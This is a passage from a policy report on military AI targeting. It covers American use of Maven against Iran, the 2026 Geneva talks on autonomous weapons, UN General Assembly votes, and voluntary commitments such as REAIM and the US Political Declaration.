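Over about 12 days, 5,500 targets is roughly 460 a day, slightly more than the 430 or so a day that Israel attacked in the first 35 days in Gaza. The comparison is rough because the two armies may count targets differently and the American force is much larger. The total also does not show that checking was careless. At half an hour per target, checking 5,500 targets would take 2,750 hours, which 29 officers working eight-hour days could complete in 12 days. The United States can easily spare 29 officers, so a shortage of people would not excuse hasty checking.

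The claim about seconds matters more, and it is ambiguous. Software that searches a week of satellite images in seconds could give officers more time to examine what it finds, but it could also lead commanders to expect an answer in seconds. Cooper described the speed as a way to decide faster "than the enemy can react", which suggests that at least some of the saved time was used to attack sooner.

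Cooper's confirmation covers only American forces. Israel may well have used Habsora or something like it against Iran, but its use of Habsora in Gaza doesn't prove that.

The war in Iran is also weak evidence that the Americans imitated anyone, because the Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, six years before the war in Gaza. According to Gulf Times' *The integration of AI in US military*, American forces had already used AI to make air strikes in Syria and Iraq more precise and to find Houthi rocket launchers in Yemen. But officials had refused to say before the war whether AI was part of combat operations against Iran, so their readiness to talk about it was new. *AI Drones and the War in Iran*, an expert discussion hosted by the Council on Foreign Relations, treated the war as a first chance to see how the Pentagon uses these tools.

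This openness counts as public justification, which the Libya case lacked. Cooper defended using fast software with a person making the final decision. Other armies could cite him to support AI-assisted targeting, but not to support approving a target after 20 seconds, because he never said how long his officers took.

American companies could impose stricter rules by forbidding certain uses in their contracts. But in January 2026, before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that AI companies make their technology available for unrestricted use, according to Defense News.

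### Sudan

Sudan would be a worrying place for these methods to appear. The army and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, have been at war there since April 2023, and both have committed grave abuses against civilians. Neither is likely to have lawyers review each new weapon carefully. Both have acquired drones from abroad, and in May 2025 drones hit Port Sudan, hundreds of kilometres from the main fighting.

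People may have carried one practice directly from Ukraine to Sudan. In September 2023, CNN reported on videos of small drones diving on Rapid Support Forces fighters around Khartoum, and a Ukrainian military source told the network that Ukrainian special services were probably responsible. The attacks resembled a style that crews had developed in Ukraine, but pilots appear to have flown these drones by hand.

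There is no good public evidence that either side in Sudan has used software to select or propose targets, perhaps partly because few independent investigators can work there. Both sides have done enormous harm with piloted drones and artillery, so they have had little need for AI. So far, the war in Sudan shows that drones spread quickly to forces with weak legal controls, but it doesn't show whether AI targeting does too.

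### What slows the spread

Training a crew on detection software takes longer than delivering it, because the crew has to learn when the software fails as well as how to use it. Officers who have never worked with such software have little basis for doubting its results.

The data may not fit the next war either. Suppose a detector recognises 70 per cent of military trucks and wrongly marks 2 per cent of civilian ones as military (the 2 per cent is invented for this example). Among 1,000 trucks near the front, 900 of them military, it would correctly mark 630 and wrongly mark 2. Among 1,000 trucks in a city, 10 of them military, it would correctly mark 7 and wrongly mark about 20. Nearly three quarters of its alerts in the city would be wrong, although the software had not changed. In practice it would probably do worse, because unfamiliar trucks, streets and weather would raise both kinds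 of error.

The footage can also be out of date. The UK Government said in June 2025 that drone technology in Ukraine changes every six weeks on average. Delayed footage is still useful for training a model to recognise tanks, but it may not include the enemy's newest drone.

Poor communications and lack of money limit the use of larger systems more than small ones. Ukraine's detector processes over 100,000 video streams a month, or about 3,300 a day. An army with 20 reconnaissance drones and unreliable radios could not supply nearly that much video, and it would also need analysts, servers and secure links. A guidance module for a single drone costs $100 or less and needs none of this. Poorer forces are therefore likely to get terminal guidance long before they can run systems like Delta or Maven.

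An army faces none of these obstacles when it lowers its standard of approval. Once it has the software, a commander can cut checking time from half an hour to 20 seconds with a single order, and outsiders may not find out for years.

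## State positions in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments that have used AI-enabled weapons in war mostly held the same positions in Geneva in 2026 as they had before. Russia opposed new rules on autonomous weapons in 2017, when it said that no working examples existed, and opposed them again in 2026, after years of drone war in Ukraine. The wars changed the arguments more than the positions, and supporters of a treaty cited the wars more openly than opponents did.

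### How one country can block a text

The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). If one government opposes a treaty, the others must either weaken their proposal until that government accepts it or give up. A government can also delay the talks by objecting to the agenda or to who may speak.

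Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks to a 2013 decision to hold informal expert meetings, which began in 2014. The more formal Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles, one of which is that the law of war applies fully to these weapons.

In 2023 the parties gave the group the new task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The experts therefore had to write the elements of an agreement without saying whether it would be a treaty. They met for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026 and worked from a draft that their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising.

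In 2025, a year before the deadline, SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, found some common ground among states but thought progress would need more political will. The annual meeting of the CCW's parties that November lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. Delegates skipped the general debate and set the dates for 2026.

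### What the experts agreed in September 2026

On 4 September 2026, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that American and Russian opposition put an agreement in doubt. The experts finished their talks in the early hours of 5 September.

Three days later, In den Bosch presented the result at a preparatory meeting for the parties' five-yearly review conference. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, records the debate, partly in interpreters' English. In den Bosch called the report "monumental". For the first time, the group had agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons. It had also agreed that complying with the law requires control and human judgement, and that people remain accountable.

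Other delegations listed what the report had lost since earlier drafts.

| Subject | What the report kept | What delegations said was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Control and human judgement, to ensure that use complies with the law | Practical guidance; human authorisation for major changes to a weapon's mission or targets |
| How the weapon behaves | People must be able to understand its use and expected effects | Reliability, predictability and traceability |
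| Prohibitions | General rules from existing law | A clear ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit |
| Checks | Measures to reduce risks, including bias | Legal reviews after someone modifies a weapon |

The transcript of 3 September, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records In den Bosch explaining that some delegations had rejected the word "shall" in one paragraph because it sounded like a treaty. Replacing it with "should" might have made existing legal duties sound optional, so he removed the whole paragraph.

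That same day Switzerland warned against deleting anything more, and Armenia welcomed the draft's passages on reliability and legal reviews. The report the group adopted no longer contained the language on reliability or on reviewing modified weapons. Austria said that "a few delegations" had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, but did not name them.

Nobody who described the report on 8 September mentioned a clause exempting weapons already in service. The report may still protect those weapons, because it sets no expectation of a new legal review when a software update changes what a drone can attack. Any new rules would also probably not cover drones that fall outside the agreed description of an autonomous weapon. These may well include drones with onboard terminal guidance, since a person usually chooses their targets.

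The United States linked practice to future rules more directly. Its delegate proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law of war to autonomous weapons, and said these exchanges "would directly inform the elaboration of an instrument". If the group adopts this idea, the armed forces that already have such weapons will supply most of the examples. This is close to the process that Bode and Huelss describe, except that it would happen openly. The exchanges could instead raise standards, if governments revealed strict procedures that others then had to match. But because the exchanges would be voluntary, an army that approves targets in 20 seconds would be unlikely to disclose this.

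### Eight states before and after their wars

Russia's statements from 2017 and 2026 offer the clearest comparison. In a working paper for the Geneva talks in November 2017, Russia called the lack of working samples the main problem in the discussion and argued against a preventive ban. On 8 September 2026, its delegate again saw no convincing case for preventive restrictions, but said that autonomous weapons had big advantages "already at this stage". Use in combat had weakened Russia's argument about the lack of working samples, but its conclusion was the same. Russia had already claimed an advantage for such weapons in 2019, when it told the Geneva group that they could make fewer mistakes than human operators.

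The Russian delegate also said that human control was important for complying with the law, and that each state should decide what form that control takes. Russia could argue that an officer controls a drone by programming it before launch, and that even drones like those reported over Kyiv in December therefore fit this position.

The United States opposed treaty negotiations in 2018 and submitted a paper that year on the humanitarian benefits of autonomy in weapons. It still favoured voluntary norms in November 2026, months after using AI-assisted targeting against Iran. But its position on wording seems to have moved a little. In 2018 American diplomats argued against making "control" the test and preferred to speak of human judgement. In September 2026 the United States accepted a report that uses both terms, and its delegate praised the passages on them. The change was towards more human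 control, and nobody has shown that the war in Iran influenced it.

Israel also opposed treaty negotiations in 2018. In September 2026 its delegate stressed that the experts' report did not commit anyone to a particular kind of agreement. He did not mention Gaza or targeting software, and had little need to, because the talks are about weapons. Israel can therefore defend its conduct in Gaza separately from its position in Geneva.

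China took no part in the four wars or the war against Iran. In April 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its narrow definition excluded any weapon that somebody could switch off. On 7 September China supported new rules for emerging military technologies, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026). The next day it asked for a mandate that everyone could accept.

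Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) summarizes a *Guardian* article reporting that Ukraine, like China, supported or would accept a new protocol. Ukraine relies on AI-enhanced drones more than almost any other country, so its position is evidence against the idea that using a technology in war makes a government resist rules on it. The evidence is second-hand, though, and willingness to accept a protocol is weaker support than campaigning for one. Ukraine might also expect a protocol to permit the terminal guidance it uses most.

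Armenia, which lost the 2020 war to Azerbaijan and its imported drones, asked the experts on 3 September 2026 to address the transfer of autonomous military technology and the risk that it could reach the wrong hands. The war may explain this concern, but the Armenian delegate did not mention it. Neither Azerbaijan nor Turkey spoke in the 8 September debate, and there is too little dated evidence to tell whether either government's position changed after 2020.

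| State | Use in war | Earlier position | Position in 2026 | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Terminal guidance; probably some drones that select targets | 2017: no preventive ban | Existing law is enough | None |
| Ukraine | Terminal guidance; one reported autonomous test attack | 2025: did not join a call for negotiations | Reportedly open to a protocol | Possibly towards a treaty |
| Israel | Decision-support systems in Gaza | 2018: against treaty talks | Reportedly against a treaty timetable | None |
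| Turkey | Supplied the Kargu-2 used in Libya; mode disputed | 2025: did not join the call | Reportedly prefers a non-binding text | Unclear |
| Azerbaijan | Loitering munitions and piloted drones | 2025: did not join the call | Silent in the 8 September debate | Unclear |
| Armenia | Mostly the target of such weapons | 2025: did not join the call | Wants transfers addressed | Unclear |
| United States | AI-assisted targeting against Iran | 2018: against treaty talks | Prefers voluntary norms; accepts "control" | Small, on wording |
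| China | None in these wars | 2018: ban on use, narrowly defined | Reportedly open to a protocol | None clear |

The 2025 call was a joint paper from 44 governments, reproduced in United Nations (2025). None of these eight states joined it. That fits the idea that states with these weapons avoid committing to rules, but it does not show that combat caused them to stay out. South Korea reportedly resisted a treaty in both 2018 and 2026, though it was not fighting a war in either year. Wanting to develop the weapons, or being allied to a country that does, could explain a state's resistance as much as having used them.

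According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the American delegation said during the November conference that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons in meetings that week. A rule that both countries accepted would cover two of the world's largest armed forces. Despite the discussion, the United States remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

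### What delegates said about the wars

The delegations that spoke most directly about current wars wanted stricter rules. On 7 September the State of Palestine said that autonomous and other new weapons are tested by their developers on people in the Global South, including Palestinians, "before being marketed internationally as battle-tested". Palestine was using the manufacturers' favourite sales claim as an argument for a treaty. It was also objecting, unusually directly, to the way wartime use, exports and diplomacy can reinforce one another.

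Ireland told the preparatory meeting that the problem was becoming more acute because forces increasingly used autonomous weapons "on the battlefield". In November a Brazilian delegate said, "These are not weapons of the future." Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) made the same argument about reports of battlefield use.

The wars influenced the case for a treaty, since the speakers cited them as a reason to act, but these statements do not establish that the wars persuaded any government to support one. If nobody had used the weapons yet, Brazil and Ireland might have wanted a treaty just as much and argued that states should act before it was too late.

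In September neither Russia nor the United States defended a particular wartime use of an autonomous weapon as a precedent. If they had, other governments could have objected, and lawyers would have had clearer evidence of what states accept.

### Britain, France, Germany and Turkey

Press reports seem to contradict each other about France and Germany. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarizes an article in *The Guardian*, includes both countries among 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate on 22 October. Two weeks after that article, the newspaper reportedly listed both, along with Britain and Turkey, among those resisting a new law and preferring a non-binding agreement.

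France and Germany both joined the 2025 paper, whose supporters said they were ready to move towards negotiations. On 8 September 2026, France said the new mandate could be to negotiate "a future instrument", but that it would work towards any mandate that could win consensus. Germany wanted to continue work on "a meaningful instrument". Neither insisted that the instrument be legally binding. They could therefore support negotiations in October and still prefer a non-binding result in November.

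Britain joined neither the 2025 paper nor the October call. In September it asked for a mandate that could "command broad support" but did not ask for negotiations. Turkey did not join the 2025 paper either. Its absence is consistent with the report that it preferred a non-binding agreement, but does not confirm that report.

### Is existing law enough?

Russia argues that the existing law of war is sufficient for autonomous weapons. The United States wants states to explain in more detail how it applies. India supports further talks but warned against stigmatising new technology or hindering legitimate research. A treaty written too early might also restrict software that would have prevented mistakes, while failing to cover weapons nobody has thought of yet.

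Singapore's objection was more practical. It called a binding agreement the "gold standard" but doubted that one would be effective without the states most able to build and use autonomous weapons. For example, a treaty that bound Ireland and New Zealand but not Russia would not have restricted the weapons Russia used against Kyiv.

Supporters of a treaty agree that existing law applies. But most governments at the November conference argued that this law was not designed for automated targeting decisions, Jurist reports. Austria added that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way.

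The ICRC proposes a two-tier treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and regulate the rest. ICRC (2026) says the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons, and argues that clear rules would save developers from costly redesigns. At the September meeting, the ICRC said that states should resolve their disagreement over the two prohibitions during negotiations instead of using it to delay negotiations.

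Suppose an army sends a drone to patrol a valley for six hours and attack anyone carrying a rifle. Under existing law, its lawyers would have to ask whether the drone can recognise a surrender, how many armed civilians live there and whether the commander took every feasible precaution. Two competent lawyers might disagree, and people outside the army might never see their reasoning. The ICRC's proposed treaty would forbid the mission because the drone targets people. Under the Russian approach, the army would decide for itself whether programming the drone counted as human control.

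The case for relying on existing law is good for weapons that attack missiles or warships far from civilians, where a new rule would add little. It is much weaker for weapons that target people, because almost all governments now endorse human control but disagree about what it requires. Singapore's objection still stands, but it concerns who would join a treaty, not whether existing law is clear enough.

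### The conference of 16–21 November

Before the conference, The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that both countries looked set to oppose binding negotiations. States that supported such negotiations differed mainly on how quickly to proceed.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within one year. An Irish-led plan from October would do this with 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. The experts had met for only 30 days in the previous three years. A slower proposal set 2028 as the deadline for a binding protocol. The United States reportedly suggested five years. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, rejected the American timetable and said states can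 negotiate a treaty within 15 months.

On Monday 16 November, Russia held up the opening of the talks in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia had signalled its objections in September, when it told the preparatory meeting that non-governmental organisations had no automatic right to speak and should not accuse states. It accepted the usual rules for that meeting only.

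By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group whose founder criticised the outcome. Early in the week, a clear majority supported the proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. Delegates then gradually weakened the text, often in private.

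| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
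| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3.30 a.m. | Elaborate an instrument by consensus |

According to Løvold, the head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The 2 a.m. text no longer included a promise of a treaty, but Russia still objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Both terms were gone from the text by 3.30 a.m., and the conference ended just before 5 a.m.

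Løvold blames both Russia and the United States. According to Bot Mutiny, diplomats told *The Guardian* that Russia was deliberately stalling, while the Americans were looking for a text that everyone could accept. These accounts are compatible, because the United States did not want a binding commitment and Russia's refusals meant that Washington did not have to block one alone.

### What the parties adopted

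The parties told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, but left the instrument's legal status undecided. Jurist reports that the group will draft the provisions and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

Changing the verb may matter less than it seems. In 2019, on a Russian initiative, the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which produced a binding treaty. The important difference is that the cybercrime committee knew it was writing a convention, while the experts in Geneva know only that they are writing an "instrument", which could be a treaty, a political declaration or a mixture of both.

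The mandate still goes further than the one from 2023, which asked only for elements of an instrument. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called it a significant step forward. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, described it as a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately. Its disappointment seems justified, because Russia and the United States can each block the text in 2028, as they could have blocked a treaty in 2026.

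Supporters could get around part of this problem by using Article 8 of the CCW, which lets any party propose a new protocol and requires the UN to convene a negotiating conference if a majority agrees. Panama and Palestine both raised this option in September. Stop Killer Robots (2026) puts the threshold at 65 parties. After the September session, Human Rights Watch reported that 70 parties supported negotiations, which would be enough if all of them agreed to a conference.

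Some of those 70 might not vote for a conference that the main military powers opposed. South Africa, for example, wanted a negotiating mandate but also wanted every major state to take part. Article 8 also requires states to adopt a new protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, and opponents could argue that this means by consensus. Governments that wanted to avoid another veto would then have to negotiate outside the CCW, as they did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which Russia, China and the United States never joined.

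## The UN General Assembly and voluntary commitments on military AI

Any one country can block a text at the Geneva talks, but not in the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote and the majority decides. The Assembly can also discuss any military technology, including the decision-support software that the Geneva talks largely leave out. But its resolutions on such subjects are not binding. Computer Weekly, a trade magazine, points out that only the Security Council can pass binding resolutions.

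A vote in the Assembly can still lead to a treaty. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and within a week the Assembly adopted the same text by a large majority. The treaty binds only the states that joined it, which do not include Russia.

### Four years of votes on autonomous weapons

The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on draft resolutions each autumn, and the full Assembly normally votes on them in December. The first resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023, asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of governments, the ICRC, campaigners, scientists and industry, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). The second set up talks in New York, which Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) describes as the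 first to include all states. The third called on the Geneva experts to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| Full Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
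| First Committee, November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| Full Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| Full Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | – | – |

The December 2024 figures come from Human Rights Watch (2024), and the December 2025 figures come from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The October 2026 figure comes from the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, which gives only the votes in favour.

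The number of supporters varies mainly because some delegations miss votes. It rose by five between the two votes in 2024, and the forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* lists the additional states as Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada. In all six votes with a full count, 90 to 93 per cent of the states that voted were in favour. Support therefore held steady while the resolutions became more demanding and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza continued.

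The votes can't show what effect the earlier wars had, because the Assembly first voted on 1 November 2023, after the wars in Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh, well into the war in Ukraine and less than four weeks into the war in Gaza. Support was also so high from the start that it had little room to rise.

In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, Deen (2026) writes that the use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars "has triggered a call for a treaty". However, calls for a treaty predate the war in Gaza. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean countries called for urgent treaty negotiations in February 2023. On 5 October 2023, two days before the Hamas-led attack on Israel, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC urged governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. The war in Gaza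 could therefore have strengthened the campaign but not started it, though the war in Ukraine could have influenced both appeals.

### How the states at war and their suppliers voted

Russia opposed the autonomous weapons resolution in each of the first three years. In 2023 its delegate told the First Committee that the draft was "aimed at undermining" the expert group in Geneva, according to UN General Assembly records. Russia has an interest in keeping the subject in a group where it can block decisions. But the Assembly has so far supported the Geneva talks instead of replacing them, since the 2025 resolution asked the experts there to finish their work.

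The names in the table's last column relate to a separate resolution on all military uses of AI. They come from the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025).

| State | Autonomous weapons, November 2023 | AI in the military domain, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Against | Against |
| Israel | Abstained | Against |
| United States | For | Against |
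| Ukraine, Armenia, Azerbaijan | Neither opposed nor abstained | For |
| Turkey | Abstained | For |
| China | Abstained | For |
| Iran | Abstained | Abstained |

The table's columns cover different resolutions, so Turkey and China may not have changed their minds. Both may find it easier to support a general discussion of military AI than a text that points towards a treaty on particular weapons. Ukraine's vote in 2025 is more informative because the country supported international discussion of military AI while its forces depended on the technology.

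The United States supported the autonomous weapons resolution in 2023 and 2024 but opposed it in 2025. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that it also switched from supporting to opposing the resolution on military AI. The American delegation said the military AI resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. Klare links this view to President Trump's aim of winning a race for dominance in AI.

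The United States voted against the resolution almost four months before the war against Iran began, so the war can't explain its change of vote. The change of government in January 2025 is a more likely cause. Before then, American forces had used AI for targeting while their government still voted for these resolutions.

### The separate talks on military AI

The Assembly first adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain in 2024. The Netherlands and South Korea introduced the next one in 2025. They proposed a step-by-step process without a fixed endpoint, according to an automatic transcript, the UN's *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). The First Committee approved the resolution by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The resolution asked states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI and arranged three days of talks for 2026.

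These talks can cover software like Habsora and Lavender, because the resolution isn't limited to weapons. But the subject is so broad that it also includes training, logistics and vehicle maintenance. A government can vote for the resolution without accepting any limit on how its officers choose targets.

A more specific resolution, demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI, drew less support. It passed in December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to a UN press release. Britain and France had voted for the general resolution on military AI but joined Russia, the United States and Israel in voting against this one. They may have had other objections to the nuclear text, but the contrast is a reason not to read the 163 votes for talks as support for stricter rules.

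The talks took place in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that they were the first of their kind under UN auspices and that the United States was among the countries that did not attend. Experts described software that recommends courses of action to commanders, as well as Maven's use against Iran. Many participants worried that faster decisions would leave less time for informed human judgement and cause unnecessary civilian deaths.

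Participants discussed options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They didn't agree on any of these, and Russia firmly opposed binding measures. Participants largely agreed, however, that more consultations would be useful. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that states spend the following months considering what the Assembly should do next.

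### What Human Rights Watch asked governments to do about targeting

A Human Rights Watch briefing for the June talks dealt directly with the kind of targeting that officers described in Gaza and left out autonomous weapons. It called for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions and asked governments to disclose immediately what part AI plays in their use of force and how this affects civilians.

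The briefing used several recent examples besides Lavender. In a 2025 exercise in Estonia, British forces tested a targeting system called ASGARD. Its developers said it cut the time between finding a target and attacking it from hours or days to minutes. In the war against Iran, American forces reportedly used Maven together with Claude, Anthropic's language model, to identify priority targets and help choose munitions.

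Human Rights Watch argues that armies are adopting AI systems faster than anyone can test them. Developers test AI mostly in simulations and trials, which can't cover every situation. Withdrawing a faulty system after it has been used in attacks doesn't undo the harm it has already caused.

The briefing therefore calls on states to develop common practices for testing, legal review and checking what happened after a strike, and to limit the speed and scale of these systems to what their users can mentally handle. These proposals are more useful than another promise to keep a human in the loop. For example, if officers in a trial missed most of the planted errors with 20 seconds per target but few with ten minutes, an army would have evidence for a minimum checking time.

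The wording of the proposed moratorium leaves compliance open to dispute. The IDF could claim that it already complies, because it says it forbids relying on Habsora or Lavender alone. A critic could answer that everything the analyst did after receiving the software's suggestion was based on it. A workable rule would have to specify what evidence an officer must examine independently of the software.

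Governments seem to have been less direct than the campaigners. In Klare's account of the June meeting, no government criticizes Israel's software. Acheson (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 5*, reports that most states called for an end to current wars during discussions of emerging technologies in the previous autumn's First Committee debate. Acheson writes for a campaign group, and a plea to end a war isn't necessarily a protest against software used in it. Neither account shows that states have accepted the 20-second checks that some officers described in Gaza.

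### The REAIM summits

The voluntary process began before the separate UN talks. The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. South Korea helped organise it and hosted the second in Seoul in September 2024. The two countries then brought the subject to the General Assembly.

The call to action from The Hague was for states to use military AI responsibly and in line with international law. China and the United States both endorsed it. Israel attended but did not endorse it, and the organisers did not invite Russia. In Seoul, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action". The Blueprint called for appropriate human involvement and for people to remain responsible and accountable for the use of military AI.

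At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final declaration. The United States and China did not. Each summit's declaration was different, so endorsement counts don't measure support for a single set of promises. Still, voluntary declarations are supposed to attract military powers that reject treaties, and by 2026 the summits had lost the support of the two largest.

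### The Political Declaration

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the Hague summit and revised it later in 2023. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. The declaration covers military AI in general, including decision-support systems.

Countries that endorse it promise, among other things, to:

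- review the legality of military AI and use it in accordance with the law of war
- have senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences
- train staff to understand a system's limits and to reduce automation bias
- test systems throughout their working lives
- define what each system is for and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways

These promises address many of the problems in the Gaza testimony. Proper training might have taught an officer that people often lend their phones to relatives, and continued testing might have revealed a change in the error rate as more families fled. But the declaration sets no minimum time for checking a target and no limit on errors. A government could give its officers a day of training, allow them 20 seconds per name and still claim to have kept its promises.

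If a government claimed to follow the declaration, nobody outside that government could easily prove otherwise. The declaration has no inspectors, no compulsory reports and no body that hears complaints. Endorsing states can meet and compare their methods, which may help a government that wants to improve but has little effect on one that wants to hide its conduct. REAIM has no mechanism for checking conduct either.

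Human Rights Watch criticises both initiatives for relying on abstract language about "responsibility", which it fears could obscure duties that states already have. This objection is fair to the call to action from The Hague but less fair to the Political Declaration, whose promises are fairly specific. They would make a reasonable checklist for an independent inspector, though no such inspector exists.

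The American position after 2024 also weakens the case for voluntary rules. American diplomats in Geneva preferred voluntary norms to a treaty, but the United States voted against the resolution on military AI, missed the June talks and declined to endorse the A Coruña declaration. It evidently objected to non-binding international processes too.

### The gap around decision-support software

No existing process combines rules on decision-support software with a way to check whether armies follow them.

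| Process | Covers decision-support software? | What it asks of states | Outside check on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks | Largely no | Draft an instrument by 2028, legal status undecided | None yet |
| Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons | Not their focus | Consult and support the Geneva talks | None |
| Assembly resolutions on military AI | Yes | Discuss risks and possible measures | None |
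| REAIM | Yes | Follow broad principles | None |
| Political Declaration | Yes | Review, test, train and oversee | None |

The missing rules are more detailed than the ordinary law of war, and would specify, for example, what an officer must see before approving a target and what records the army must keep.

### Have the wars moved attention to decision support?

Since 2023, governments have given more attention to decision-support software while continuing to address autonomous weapons. The October 2026 resolution still drew 163 votes, and the Geneva talks received a new mandate in November.

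The wars gave campaigners examples and arguments, as the Human Rights Watch briefing shows, but it is less clear that the wars changed governments' priorities. They most likely made part of an existing agenda more urgent. REAIM and the Political Declaration both covered military AI in general eight months before the war in Gaza, and the Netherlands and South Korea would probably have taken the subject to the UN even without the wars. The timing is still consistent with some influence, since the Assembly's first resolution on military AI came in the year after +972 Magazine reported on Habsora and Lavender.

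Researchers could test whether the war in Gaza shifted governments' attention to decision-support software by studying their statements in Geneva, where the official subject has stayed the same. They could count the delegations that raised the software before October 2023, between then and the Lavender report of April 2024, and afterwards. A sudden rise after the reports about Gaza, with delegations citing those reports as a reason, would be good evidence that the war had shifted attention. A steady rise from February 2023 would instead point to REAIM and the general growth of AI. Counting mentions in the new UN talks wouldn't settle the question, because those talks invite governments to discuss the software.

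Drafts and internal instructions would be even stronger evidence. If a foreign ministry had told its diplomats to cover decision-support software in a proposal because of Gaza or Iran, that would clearly link the proposal to the war. The proposal's text would show whether the ministry wanted stricter checks on its own officers or only more discussion.

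## Which oversight standards are likely to follow

The main military powers will probably not agree to a binding treaty before 2030. More likely results are a non-binding text from Geneva, national rules that differ widely, and perhaps a treaty among states that mostly do not use AI weapons. Earlier weapons bans show how such a treaty could come about and why AI is a harder case than mines or lasers.

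### Mines, cluster munitions and lasers

| Weapon | First use | Treaty | Time between them | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mines | 1862, in the American Civil War; mass use from 1939 | 1997 | 135 years | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, both Koreas |
| Cluster munitions | Second World War | 2008 | About 65 years | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Turkey, Ukraine |
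| Blinding lasers | No wide use | 1995 | The ban came first | Some CCW parties, but no permanent member of the Security Council |

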